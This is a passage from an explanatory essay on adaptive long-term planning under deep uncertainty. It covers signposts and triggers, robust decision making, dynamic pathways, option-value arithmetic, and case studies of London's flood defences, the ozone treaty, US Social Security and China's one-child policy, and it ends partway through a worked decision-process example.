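Tetlock's older study gives more direct evidence, because its nuclear specialists were more accurate than the generalists at both 5 and 25 years. Early scores may therefore be useful when the same causes operate throughout, as they did in the spread of nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence about a danger that has never occurred. The tournament's next group of questions comes due in 2030 and will show whether forecasters who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight.

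### When the plan removes the evidence

Every method so far assumes that events will eventually show whether the forecast was right. A plan that prevents the predicted danger can remove that evidence. If a city acts on a flood forecast and then stays dry for twenty years, it may have averted a disaster or wasted its money, and the outcome will look much the same either way.

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If it is real, the chance of disaster within twenty years is 60% without their plan and 5% with it. If it isn't real, there will be no disaster. Without the plan, twenty quiet years would lower the probability that the danger is real from 50% to 29%. With the plan, they would lower it only to 49%. Officials who ignore the plan's effect will conclude that the warning was exaggerated and may cancel the protection that kept them safe. The plan's supporters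 can make the opposite mistake and credit it for every quiet year, which would let them defend a useless plan indefinitely.

Ordinary conditional forecasts do not solve this. Karger and colleagues imagine asking a forecaster how many Americans will die of Covid-19 if the government requires masks, and how many if it does not. Governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are rising, so the forecaster may predict more deaths with the rule than without it, even while believing that masks save lives. To avoid this, the researchers ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy at once and everything else stayed the same. They had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimate the effects of 13 policies this way, using reciprocal scoring. The estimates gave a ranking of the policies, but no one can check them against the death toll in the same country without those policies.

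A forecast is harder to check when the plan based on it changes the quantity that was forecast. A sea wall does not change the sea level, so engineers can still measure whether the rise is 4 mm or 8 mm. Boston's conservation programme affected demand, which its planners had forecast, so meter readings could not show what demand would have been without the programme.

A comparison group can provide the missing evidence, as it did in Riverside. A water authority willing to make some districts wait could repair leaks in the others first and compare the two groups. The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, had no comparison group because there is only one atmosphere. They had to rely on measurements of ozone-depleting chemicals and on models of what would have happened without the treaty.

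## Plans designed to be revised

In Boston's decision rule, the average water demand that managers watched is a signpost, a measure planners use to check whether an assumption still holds. The threshold is a trigger, the value at which planners must begin a set action or review.

Since the 1990s, researchers have turned this idea into general methods for planning under deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses the term for situations where analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are or how much each is worth.

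### Assumption-based planning

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, devised assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan 30 years ahead when the Soviet Union collapsed. The army had been planning by extending past trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how to start from an existing plan and look for ways it could fail.

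Planners first list the plan's important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change. They then ask which could fail within the plan's time span. Dewar and colleagues warn that analysts tend to predict what will happen instead of asking what could happen, and they recommend bringing in outsiders for this step. For each vulnerable assumption, the planners choose signposts, shaping actions to help keep it true, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. In Boston, repairing leaks would count as shaping, and designing a river diversion without building it would count as hedging.

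Planners can postpone an action if they expect a warning that the assumption is failing, early enough for the action to work. If they expect no warning, they can postpone it only if it would still help after the assumption had failed. When a signpost changes, they start the postponed actions, and if the assumption has failed, they plan again without it.

Dewar and colleagues illustrate this with the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering an expensive platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high. Prices could fall if the Soviet Union opened up and European countries stopped limiting its share of their market to 35%. Shell's planners listed people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, and in 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. Shell had already worked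 to cut the platform's cost and had avoided buying oil companies at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, it bought reserves at half the price of six months earlier. Because this is a single success chosen afterwards, it is better evidence of how the method works than of how often it succeeds.

Ten assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations, and Dewar and colleagues advise planners to study the ten single failures and add a combination only when there is a clear reason. This keeps the work manageable, but the method can miss cases where several assumptions fail together, as they may in a recession.

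### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues, also at RAND, used computers to examine many more combinations. Their method, robust decision making, needs four inputs: the uncertainties planners can't control, the actions they can take, their measures of success, and a model that connects these. The computer runs each strategy through many possible futures and calculates its regret in each one, which is how far its result falls short of the best result any of the strategies achieves in that future. Planners pick a strategy with low regret in most futures, have the computer search for futures in which it fails, then change the strategy and search again.

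The researchers demonstrated this with a simple model of economic growth and pollution in the 21st century, which had 43 uncertain inputs. They began with 16 fixed strategies, each of which sped up the fall in pollution per unit of output by a set amount in rich and poor countries. Each one failed badly in many futures. Modest efforts were too weak if the economy grew quickly, and a crash programme wasted money if pollution was going to fall anyway.

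Next they tried strategies that set a pollution target about ten years ahead and adjusted policy each year to meet it. These did better, but in one future the cost of meeting the target wrecked the economies of poor countries. So they added a strategy called Safety Valve, in which governments relax the target whenever meeting it would cost more than 1% of economic output a year. Safety Valve had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In those 51, the best alternative was a looser target that governments enforced regardless of cost.

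Lempert and colleagues calculated how likely the 51 futures would have to be before the alternative became the better choice, rather than asking experts how likely those futures were. Each of the 51 would need to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, which gives the 51 a combined chance of about 18%. People who disagree about the exact probability can still agree on the strategy if they all think it is below 18%.

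The output is therefore a strategy and a short description of the bet that anyone adopting it is making. When a signpost changes, planners follow the rule written into the strategy, as governments do here when the yearly cost passes 1%. Lempert and colleagues stress that the model was far too simple to guide real policy. A strategy can also be robust only against futures the model can produce.

### Dynamic adaptive policy pathways

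The third method puts more emphasis on the order of actions. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) starts with numerical targets, scenarios that unfold year by year, and a list of possible actions. For each action, it estimates a tipping point, the conditions under which the action no longer meets the target. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's sell-by date, and it differs between scenarios.

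Their example is the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry summers. The target was to limit water shortages to no more than about once in ten years for the next century. The table shows some of the options, with sell-by dates based mostly on expert judgement and earlier studies.

| Action | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the lake level vary more under the current policy | 2030–2040 | None or minor |
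| Raise the spring level by 0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | None or minor |
| Manage regional water more efficiently | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Raise the spring level by 0.6 m | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Raise the spring level by 1.1 m | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Switch to crops that tolerate drought or salt | After 2100 | Moderate |

Haasnoot and colleagues draw the options like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its sell-by date, with stations where planners can change to another line. One route starts with more efficient water use, continues with raising the lake by 0.1 m, and later branches towards raising it further or growing different crops. Someone who trusts engineering and someone who wants farming to adapt to nature would choose different branches, but both could accept the first step. They can put off their argument about 2080 as long as both branches stay open.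 To keep the higher lake possible, the government would have to restrict building along the shore now and design any replacement sluices for the higher level.

The finished plan lists what to do immediately, what to prepare, which signposts to watch and which values should trigger a response. When a signpost reaches its trigger value, planners may defend the plan, correct it, take advantage of an unexpected opportunity or, if the plan's basic assumptions have failed, reassess the whole plan.

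The dates in the table are uncertain. Haasnoot and colleagues first estimated that the existing policy would meet the target for about 30 years. Newer model results in the same paper put the figure at about 50 years, so a planner who treated the first estimate as a deadline would have acted about 20 years early.

### The condition for correcting a plan in time

A sell-by date is also not the date by which planners must decide, because most actions take years to carry out. To correct a plan in time, planners need

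time to detect + time to decide + time to build < time left before the threshold.

The coastal city planned for the sea to rise by 4 mm a year, but the true rate may be 8 mm. If its defences are adequate until the sea has risen by 240 mm, they will last until year 60 at the slower rate and year 30 at the faster one. Suppose the city takes three years to decide what to do. That is a realistic time. The latest full review of the Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, began in mid-2023, according to HHNK's *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, and produced its conclusions in September 2026.

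The table shows how many years of readings the city can gather before it must start deciding, alongside the earlier figures for a sceptic who initially gives 8 mm a 10% probability.

| Years to build | Years of readings available | Chance of picking the wrong rate | Belief in 8 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 4% | 98% |
| 12 | 15 | 13% | 58% |
| 17 | 10 | 27% | 19% |
| 22 | 5 | 41% | 11% |

If a defence takes seven years to build, the city can wait until the evidence is clear. If it takes 22 years, the city must decide when its readings are barely better than chance, and if it takes 27 years or more, before it has any readings at all. Real projects can take this long. London's flood planners intend to decide on the future of the Thames Barrier by 2040 and have the chosen option in place by 2070, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

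A city in this position can act on weaker evidence. If a defence would prevent damage worth six times its cost, it is worth building whenever the chance of needing it is above one in six, or about 17%. The sceptic in the third row, at 19%, should therefore vote to build, even though they still think the sea is probably rising by 4 mm. With a trigger set at the usual 95% standard of scientific proof, the city would act much too late.

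The city can also shorten the lead time by buying the land, finishing the designs and getting the permits in advance. If this cuts construction from 17 years to 12, the city gains five more years of readings, and its chance of picking the wrong rate falls from 27% to 13%. These preparations can be worth paying for even if the city never builds.

### What it is worth to wait

Suppose the city can build a large defence for 70 million now, or a small one for 40 million that may need an upgrade costing 80 million in 20 years. At 3% interest, the upgrade costs 80 ÷ 1.03²⁰ = 44.3 million in today's money. If *p* is the chance that the city will need it, the small defence costs an average of

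40 + 44.3*p*,

which is less than 70 as long as *p* is below 30 ÷ 44.3, or about 68%.

If the chance of needing the upgrade is 50%, the small defence costs 62.1 million on average and saves 7.9 million. The saving comes from being able to skip the second stage, since a city that committed to both stages today would pay 84.3 million. The 7.9 million is the option value, or what it is worth to keep the choice open until more is known, and it depends heavily on the interest rate. At 1%, the small defence is better only if the chance of needing the upgrade is below 46%, and at 5% it is better in almost every case.

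All this assumes the city learns in time that it needs the upgrade. Suppose the warning comes five years late, so the upgrade is not ready until year 25, and floods cause an average of 15 million in damage in each of the five years before that. In today's money, the damage comes to 38.0 million and the delayed upgrade to 38.2 million. If the chance of needing the upgrade is 50%, the small defence now costs 78.1 million on average, and the large one is cheaper. The break-even chance drops from 68% to 39%.

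Real signposts produce false alarms as well as late warnings. Suppose each error has the same probability *e*, and a false alarm makes the city pay for an upgrade it doesn't need. With an even chance of needing the upgrade, the small defence then costs an average of 62.1 + 38.1*e* million, which is cheaper than the large defence only if *e* is below about 21%. If the city relies on sea-level readings alone, 10 years of them give too many errors (27%, for an average cost of 72.4 million), but 15 years are enough (13%, 67.1 million). Because the small defence's advantage depends on monitoring, a planner who doubts that anyone will keep it up for 20 years has reason to prefer the large defence.

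### Objections to flexible plans

Flexibility costs money even when everything goes well. A city that builds in two stages pays 120 million for what it could have had for 70 million, and land it reserves for later works can't be used for housing. The option-value calculation shows when the extra cost is worth paying, but the people who pay to keep an option open may not be the ones who benefit from it decades later.

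Choosing a good signpost is difficult too. Dewar and colleagues tried to find one for the assumption that the United States would continue to keep the peace around the world. They considered United Nations interventions in its place, but could not say how many would prove that the assumption had failed. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that peak river flows vary too much from year to year for Dutch water managers to learn soon whether climate change is making floods worse. They suggest watching things that change gradually, such as sea level, population and the area of farmland under each crop. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a study of early warnings for abrupt changes, recommends weighing the consequences of false alarms and missed warnings separately for each forecast horizon, which makes noisy triggers usable but doesn't reduce the noise.

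Officials can also ignore a clear trigger, or use the search for more evidence as an excuse to delay. The Boston region drew more water than its safe yield for almost twenty years while it studied new supplies. Haasnoot and colleagues count it as an advantage that planners can work out how long a decision can be postponed when politicians are unwilling to act. The same calculation gives the last safe date for deciding. If the plan publishes that date, everyone can see when an official has missed it, which makes delay embarrassing but doesn't prevent it.

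The most serious problem is that some goals depend on people believing that the plan will not change. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal. The right shaping action is to stand your ground and look fierce, but hedging by backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Similarly, a government that openly prepares for its pollution limits to fail may convince companies that they needn't invest in cleaner factories. Dewar and colleagues suggest keeping such hedges secret or delaying them until the shaping actions are clearly failing, but an elected government can seldom keep them secret, and delaying them leaves less time to prepare.

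Safety Valve's worst case shows the harm that a loss of commitment could do. Cutting pollution was expensive, so governments relaxed the target, pollution kept rising, and waves of epidemics devastated the population of poor countries. A firm target badly damaged those countries' economies but kept pollution below the level that caused the collapse. Lempert and colleagues call this scenario perverse, partly because the model's future leaders cared nothing about human health. Still, it suggests that planners can leave the means open while making the goal hard to change, especially where crossing a threshold would do permanent damage.

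### How the methods have done in use

Dewar and colleagues admitted that no short-term test could prove that a planning method works. Even following one plan for decades would not be enough without a competing plan for comparison. They settled for asking whether planners found the method useful, which is a weak test because planners may like a method that makes no difference to the result.

The Dutch Delta Programme is the largest trial so far. It adopted an adaptive approach in 2011, but in 2021 de Jong, de Vries and Timmermans wrote in *The practice of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* that little was known about how it worked in practice. Officials can adjust the programme's strategies every year and must review them fully every six years, according to the programme's *Adaptive delta management*. The first full review ran from 2018 to 2020.

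The second review led to a much bigger change. The programme's summary, Deltaprogramma (2026), calls for stronger efforts on flood safety, fresh water and land use, and states that continuing on the present course is not an option. Co Verdaas, the government commissioner in charge, said that spending must rise from about 1% of national income, just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2% (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*). Even that would not prevent all the damage. The programme is also reserving space along all major waters for stronger dikes and preparing for the storm surge barriers to wear out after 2050.

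Officials found their own plan inadequate and said so in 2026, 24 years before its main goals fall due. This is good evidence that regular reviews can detect a problem early. It does not yet show that the problem will be corrected, which depends on whether the government finds the money. Nobody knows whether officials would have reached the same conclusion in 2026 with an ordinary plan that had no signposts or pathways.

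Few countries have got as far as the Dutch. The NAP Global Network's *How Countries Are Advancing Monitoring, Evaluation, and Learning* (2025) examined 62 national climate adaptation plans from developing countries. Most acknowledged the need for monitoring, but only a few named dedicated funding, a timeline or a roadmap for it. ClimateXChange's *International review of setting and monitoring climate change adaptation targets* also lists unstable funding among the main obstacles, along with gaps in the data and overstretched public bodies. If a country pays nobody to watch its signposts, the time to detect in the timing condition has no upper limit.

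Researchers have meanwhile kept refining the methods on computers. *Low-regret Pathways for the Energy Transition under Uncertainty* (2026) combines ideas from two of them. It finds the conditions under which each energy strategy has the lowest regret and treats them much like tipping points. *The Battle of the Water Futures* (2025) sets up a competition in which teams plan the same national water grid under deep uncertainty. This provides the competing plans that Dewar and colleagues said were missing, and it can show which method works best under simulated surprises. It can't test whether a real water authority would still check its signposts after 20 years, or act when one reached its trigger.

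## Long plans that were corrected and long plans that were not

Some authorities have kept checking a long plan for decades and have acted on what they found. The agency in charge of London's flood defences changed several deadlines in 2023, and the countries in the treaty to protect the ozone layer have tightened its limits several times since 1987. But the United States has known for about thirty years that its state pension funds will run short and has not closed the gap. China kept limiting births for more than twenty years after fertility fell below the level that keeps a population steady. These cases differ enough to give some idea of what a correction requires, though four well-known cases can't show how often long plans fail.

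### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier, a line of steel gates across the river in east London, has protected the city from storm surges since 1982. Upstream, river walls keep out ordinary high tides, and the gates close when a tide could go over the walls. More than about 50 closures a year would leave too little time for maintenance, so the walls will have to be higher as the sea rises. Downstream, the walls alone must hold back storm surges.

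The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, began planning for higher seas in 2002 and published its *TE2100 Plan* (2012). The plan assumed that the sea would rise by 90 cm by 2100, but it could be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 m. It called for higher walls downstream by 2040 and upstream by 2065, and for an improved or new barrier by 2070. The heights in the plan are fixed but the dates can change, so if the sea rises faster than expected, the city will need the same walls sooner.

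Every five years the agency checks ten indicators, and every ten years it reviews the whole plan. Five indicators concern the water and the defences: sea level, storm surges, river flows, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. The others cover people and property, erosion, wildlife habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) summarises the first check, which changed none of the plan's dates. The sea rose 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than planners had assumed. The barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14, after record rainfall, but officials thought it too early to tell whether a trend had begun. They had no data on waves and could not measure the tidal habitat accurately.

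The ten-year monitoring review (Environment Agency, 2021) found that the sea had risen by 3.6 mm a year since 1990, about as the plan had projected. The number of barrier closures a year showed no statistically significant increase and had exceeded ten only three times. Most river flows had increased over 30 years, but they vary so much that the increases could be due to chance.

Even so, the agency made several changes in 2023, which it lists in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

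| Item | 2012 plan | 2023 update | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the upstream walls | By 2065 | By 2050 | Higher sea-level projection, higher starting level, tidal cycles |
| Choose what to do about the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 | More time for planning and approval |
| Planning time for the downstream walls | 5 years | 10–15 years | Longer estimate of lead time |
| Have the improved or new barrier working | By 2070 | By 2070 | No change |
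| Loss of tidal habitat by 2105 | 1,200 hectares | 598 hectares | Corrected projection |

Only the upstream date moved mainly because of the climate. It moved because of a new forecast, since the measured sea level was still close to the old forecast. National projections published in 2018 included a rise of 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100 in their highest scenario, and the agency decided to plan for it. The agency had also found that ordinary high tides started from a higher level than it had thought. Brand and Haigh give a third reason in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. The agency and the University of Southampton had built a program that simulates future closures many times over, and it includes slow tidal cycles, at the peaks of which the barrier has to close more often. When the Environment Agency announced the update in *Thames Estuary 2100*, in May 2023, it credited accelerating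 sea-level rise and better climate models, which are only part of the explanation.

The agency changed the planning and decision dates because it had a better idea of how long the work takes. Planning for the downstream walls takes 10 to 15 years, so it has to begin between 2025 and 2030 to meet the 2040 deadline, even without allowing for construction. The climate evidence alone might have permitted a later deadline for these walls, because storm surges turned out to start from a lower level than the agency had assumed. The agency had already allowed more time for the barrier once before. After a public consultation in 2009, it shortened the plan's middle phase from 35 years to 15 so that the final phase could start in 2050.

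The dates for replacing the Thames Barrier may have to change again. On 6 August 2026 the agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its project page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). That month The Greenwich Wire (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates close more often than anticipated. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build, which is plausible because the present one began operating 29 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it. If it takes 30 years, a barrier needed by 2070 requires a decision in 2040, as planned, but one needed between 2050 and 2060 requires a decision between 2020 and 2030.

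The officials' forecast has not yet become policy. The agency still gave 2070 as the deadline when it last revised its guidance, *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, in December 2025, and it told the newspaper only that it was assessing the options. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, reports more than 221 closures since 1982, or about five a year. The newspaper's figure of 50 a year by 2035 would be a tenfold rise in nine years. If it is right, the barrier will reach its maintenance limit 15 years before the higher upstream walls are due.

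### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the ozone layer and destroy part of it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required richer countries to halve their production and use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Models at the time forecast a gradual loss of ozone over many decades. They had not predicted the hole that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985, and researchers still disagreed about its cause when countries signed the treaty.

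The negotiators expected to revise the limits. Article 6 of the treaty requires the member countries to assess them in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, with the help of expert panels. Under Article 2, the members can then tighten the limits on any gas the treaty already covers. If they can't all agree, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the richer countries voting and most of the poorer ones. The new limits bind every member without further ratification. Adding a new gas is slower, because each country must ratify an amendment for itself.

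The 1987 limits soon proved much too weak. Within weeks of the signing, scientists who had flown instruments into the Antarctic ozone hole linked it to chlorine from CFCs. By 1988 others had found that ozone was also declining over the populated north. Under the original limits, the amount of chlorine in the upper air would have kept rising. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their date forward to 1996.

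A later correction addressed a side effect of the treaty. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so in 2016 the members agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons too.

Countries report their own production of ozone-depleting gases every year, but scientists also measure the gases in the air. In 2018, those measurements allowed them to report something they could not have learned from the production figures alone: CFC-11, a banned gas, was declining more slowly than the official figures implied. Measurements from South Korea and Japan then helped them trace much of the extra gas to eastern China. The Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply.

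The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because of its procedure for tightening limits, and partly because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell the substitutes. The Paris Agreement on climate change also schedules a review every five years, but each country sets its own target, and fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs. The first review, in 2023, found that the world was far from meeting the agreement's goals, but countries could not impose deeper cuts on one another by vote.

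### American pensions after 1983

Social Security, the American state pension system, pays benefits mostly out of a tax on current workers' wages. In early 1983 its main fund was months from running out. Congress brought forward tax increases, began to tax some benefits and set the full pension age to rise from 65 to 67 over several decades. Government actuaries calculated that, with these changes, income and costs would balance over the 75 years to 2057. They expected the fund to build up large reserves while the baby boomers worked and to draw on them once that generation retired.

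The law requires the funds' trustees to report on the funds' finances every year, and each report includes a new 75-year projection. The 2026 report was the 86th since the system began, according to the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare's *Highlights of the 2026 Report* (2026). The annual reports revealed the error in the 1983 forecast within about a decade. By the mid-1990s the trustees expected the combined retirement and disability funds to run out around 2030, and every report since then has given a year between 2029 and 2042.

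Part of the shortfall arises because each new 75-year projection drops a year at the near end and adds one at the far end, when there are more retirees per worker. A plan that balances exactly over 75 years can therefore be out of balance a year later even if every forecast was right. The funds also took in less tax than expected, because a growing share of wages went to people who earned more than the limit on taxable pay.

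The latest projection runs to 2100 and puts the average gap at 4.42% of taxable wages, up from 3.82% a year earlier (Social Security Administration, 2026). The retirement fund alone will run out in the fourth quarter of 2032. Combined with the disability fund, it will last until the third quarter of 2034, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026). Incoming taxes would then cover 83% of promised benefits, falling to 65% by 2100. At 83%, a pension of $2,000 a month would drop to $1,660.

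The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) puts Social Security's funding gap at 2.3 times what the trustees projected in 2010. The 2010 figure works out to about 1.9% of taxable wages. Closing the gap by tax alone would have cost roughly $1,150 a year on a $60,000 salary in 2010, shared between the worker and the employer, and would cost about $2,650 in 2026.

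Waiting caused only part of the increase. The gap grew by 0.60 percentage points between the 2025 and 2026 reports, and most of that growth must have come from new laws or from changes in the trustees' data and assumptions. If the moving window had caused all of it, the year added at the end would have to be about 45 points worse than the year it replaced (0.60 × 75), which is more than the whole programme costs.

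Congress has made changes but has not closed the gap. In 2015 it moved some tax revenue from the retirement fund to the disability fund, which was about to run out. In January 2025 a new law raised pensions for many former public employees and slightly increased the shortfall. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026) reports that the system has run a deficit in each of the last five years and that the trustees expect one in every remaining year to 2100.

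Congress has fewer choices the longer it waits, even though the 1983 reform also came at the last moment and kept pensions paid. The first people affected by that reform's higher pension age had about twenty years to prepare, and Congress can no longer give that much notice of a change needed by 2034.

### China's one-child policy

In September 1980 the leaders of China's Communist Party published an open letter asking members to have only one child. They wanted to keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000, and wrote that a different policy could follow in thirty years, once rapid growth had eased. The policy drew on hundred-year projections by Song Jian, a missile scientist, and his colleagues. They calculated that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. That assumption was pessimistic, because fertility had already fallen from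 almost six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade.

The government monitored the results through censuses, surveys and local records, but the policy made these figures less accurate. Parents hid children to escape fines, and local officials hid them to meet their quotas. When surveys in the early 1990s showed fertility well below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population steady, many officials attributed this to unreported births. The 2000 census implied about 1.2 children per woman, but the family planning commission used an estimate of 1.8. Demographers later settled on estimates between the two. The dispute hardly mattered for deciding whether to keep the policy, since all of these figures were below 2.1.

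Supporters could still argue that fertility was low only because of the policy, a common difficulty when a plan changes the thing it was based on. But some evidence suggested that families would stay small without the one-child rule. From 1985, Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi province, allowed couples two children if they married late and waited between births, and its population grew more slowly than the country's. A single county might be unusual, but China's fertility had also fallen steeply before 1980.

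The government allowed more exceptions from 1984, mainly for rural couples whose first child was a girl, but it kept the main rule and wrote it into national law in 2001. Leading demographers appealed for change in 2004 without success. In 2013 the government allowed a second child to couples in which either partner was an only child, and it extended this to all couples from 2016. Since 2021 it has allowed couples three children.

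Births in China rose to about 18 million in 2016 and then fell to about 9 million in 2023. Relaxing the one-child rule earlier might not have raised them much either, since fertility is also very low in South Korea, which never had such a rule. But officials had forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised, and every year of delay prolonged that coercion. This was the strongest reason to end the rule, and a review of the population target alone would not have covered it.

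### What delayed the corrections

The table gives a rough delay for each case, from clear evidence that the plan needed changing to the first major correction.

| Plan | Evidence | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| London's flood defences | New sea-level projections, 2018 | New deadlines, 2023 | 5 years |
| Ozone treaty | CFCs linked to the Antarctic hole, 1987 | Phase-out agreed, 1990 | 3 years |
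| Social Security | Funds expected to run out around 2030, mid-1990s | None by 2026 | About 30 years so far |
| One-child policy | Fertility below 2.1, early 1990s | Two children for all, 2016 | Over 20 years |

Better measurement would not have removed the longest delay, which was Social Security's, because the program has had the most regular projections of the four and its trustees have warned of the same problem every year. Gaps in the data did little harm in London. The agency lacked wave measurements at its first review and cancelled a survey of public attitudes during the Covid-19 pandemic, but it could still set new dates because its records of sea level and tides continued. A missing measurement does much more harm when it is the only one that could expose the error. If the air-monitoring stations had closed once countries reported that CFC production had ended, the new emissions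 of CFC-11 could have continued unnoticed.

When staff leave, an agency can lose the knowledge needed to interpret such records. If a tenth of its staff leave each year, 35% of the original team will remain after ten years, 7% after 25 and 0.5% after 50. The London plan limits this problem fairly well because it records the reason for each deadline, so an engineer who joins in 2035 can put a new sea-level projection into the same calculation. The plan was less complete on land use, where reviewers had to spend the first five-year check working out how to measure the indicator.

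Turnover can also help correct a long plan, since newcomers have less reason to defend old decisions. China's one-child policy began to loosen in 2013, the year after new party leaders took over and a few months after the government merged the family planning commission with the health ministry. The merger removed a body whose main job was to carry out the policy and which had long supplied the figures used to judge it. The timing doesn't prove that either change caused the reform.

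Future income was probably a stronger motive for keeping China's birth limits than sunk costs, the unrecoverable money or effort often blamed when people stick to a failing plan. Twenty-four provinces collected about 20 billion yuan in fines for unauthorised births in 2012, and many local officials owed their jobs to the policy. London's planners had less to defend because they had not yet built anything to replace the barrier. They favoured two of the options in 2012, but put the others back under consideration after a review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become more similar.

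To keep those options open, the agency needs rights to land for every one of them until it chooses, in an area where demand for land is very high. One council warned in its response to the consultation on the update that waiting until 2030 could let new development block some of the good sites (Environment Agency, 2023).

A correction is also harder to make when the people who pay for it now will see little of the benefit. Suppose a new barrier costs £20 billion, the lowest figure in the Financial Times report. At 3% interest, delaying the whole cost by ten years reduces it to £14.9 billion in today's money. A finance minister can count that saving at once, while the extra flood risk falls on a later government. American pensions present the same problem, because higher taxes would show up on the next payslip while the cut in benefits is still eight years away. Correction was easier under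 the ozone treaty because the substitutes were affordable and companies could profit from them.

In London, responsibility for the defences is divided. The agency sets the deadlines but maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, which make up 39% of their length. An 1879 law lets it repair a neglected wall in London and charge the owner, but elsewhere it has no express power to make owners do the work. People who answered the consultation asked who would pay for higher walls and what would happen if an owner refused. Rosanes reports that some agency staff doubt the upstream work is feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part. Nobody has yet decided how to fund a new barrier.

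The ozone treaty's members have to reassess its limits on a schedule, and they can impose tighter ones by a vote. Social Security's trustees also have to report on a schedule, but they cannot change taxes or benefits, and Congress does not have to act on their reports. If Congress passes no law before the program's combined trust funds run out, benefits will fall by about 17%.

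## Algorithms that plan and replan over decades

Congress has to pass a new law whenever it wants to respond to a pension forecast that has worsened. A decision rule would set the response in advance, and a computer can help choose the rule.

One way is to fix the form of the rule and let the computer find the numbers. A coastal city's rule might be to raise its sea wall by *x* centimetres whenever the sea comes within *y* centimetres of a danger mark. The computer tries many pairs of *x* and *y* on thousands of simulated futures and keeps the pair with the lowest average cost. Garner and Keller (2017), in *Using Direct Policy Search to Identify Robust Strategies*, tried this kind of search on a simple model of coastal defence. The search gave better solutions than the traditional approach and took less computing than optimising every action over time.

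The search covers only rules of the chosen form. A more general method computes the best action for every belief the planner might hold at each date.

### A decision process with two possible climates

A partially observable Markov decision process describes a planner who can't directly see the state their decision depends on. Perth's engineers could measure rainfall, but they could not see whether the climate had changed. Here the climate is the hidden state, building and waiting are actions, and rainfall is the observation. The planner's belief is the probability they give to each possible state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the planner can use the belief in place of the whole history of observations.

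Suppose a city is considering a desalination plant. One decade in five will be dry if its climate is unchanged, and four in five if the climate has shifted. Without the plant, shortages cost the city 100 million in each dry decade. The plant costs 140 million and ends the shortages as soon as it is built. The city can build it at the start of any of the next five decades. For simplicity, the calculation stops after 50 years and treats each decade's costs as if they fell at its start.

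Let *b* be the city's belief that the climate has shifted. After a dry decade, Bayes' rule changes it to

*b*′ = 0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*)),

and after a wet decade the 0.8 and the 0.2 swap places. A belief of 50% therefore becomes 80% or 20%. If the climate could also shift during the plan, the computer would first adjust *b* for that chance.

The Bellman equation then gives the lowest average cost the city can achieve:

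*V*ₜ(*b*) = min over *a* of [ *C*(*b*, *a*) + *γ* ∑ₒ P(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*ₜ₊₁(*b*′) ].

*V*ₜ(*b*) is that lowest cost, counted from decade *t* onward for a city with belief *b*. An action *a* has an average cost of *C*(*b*, *a*) in the current decade. An observation *o*, here a dry or a wet decade, has probability P(*o* | *b*, *a*). The sum covers both observations, each of which leads to its own new belief *b*′. The factor *γ* converts the next decade's costs into today's money, and at 3% interest a year it is 1 ÷ 1.03¹⁰, or 0.744.

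The computer starts with the last decade, after which there are no more costs to count, and works backwards. For a city that starts at 50%, waiting costs an average of 50 million in the first decade. If that decade is dry, the belief rises to 80% and the city should build for 140 million, because waiting longer would cost at least 166 million. If it is wet, the belief falls to 20% and the city does best never to build, at an average cost of 87 million. Waiting therefore costs

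50 + 0.744 × (0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 87) = 134 million,

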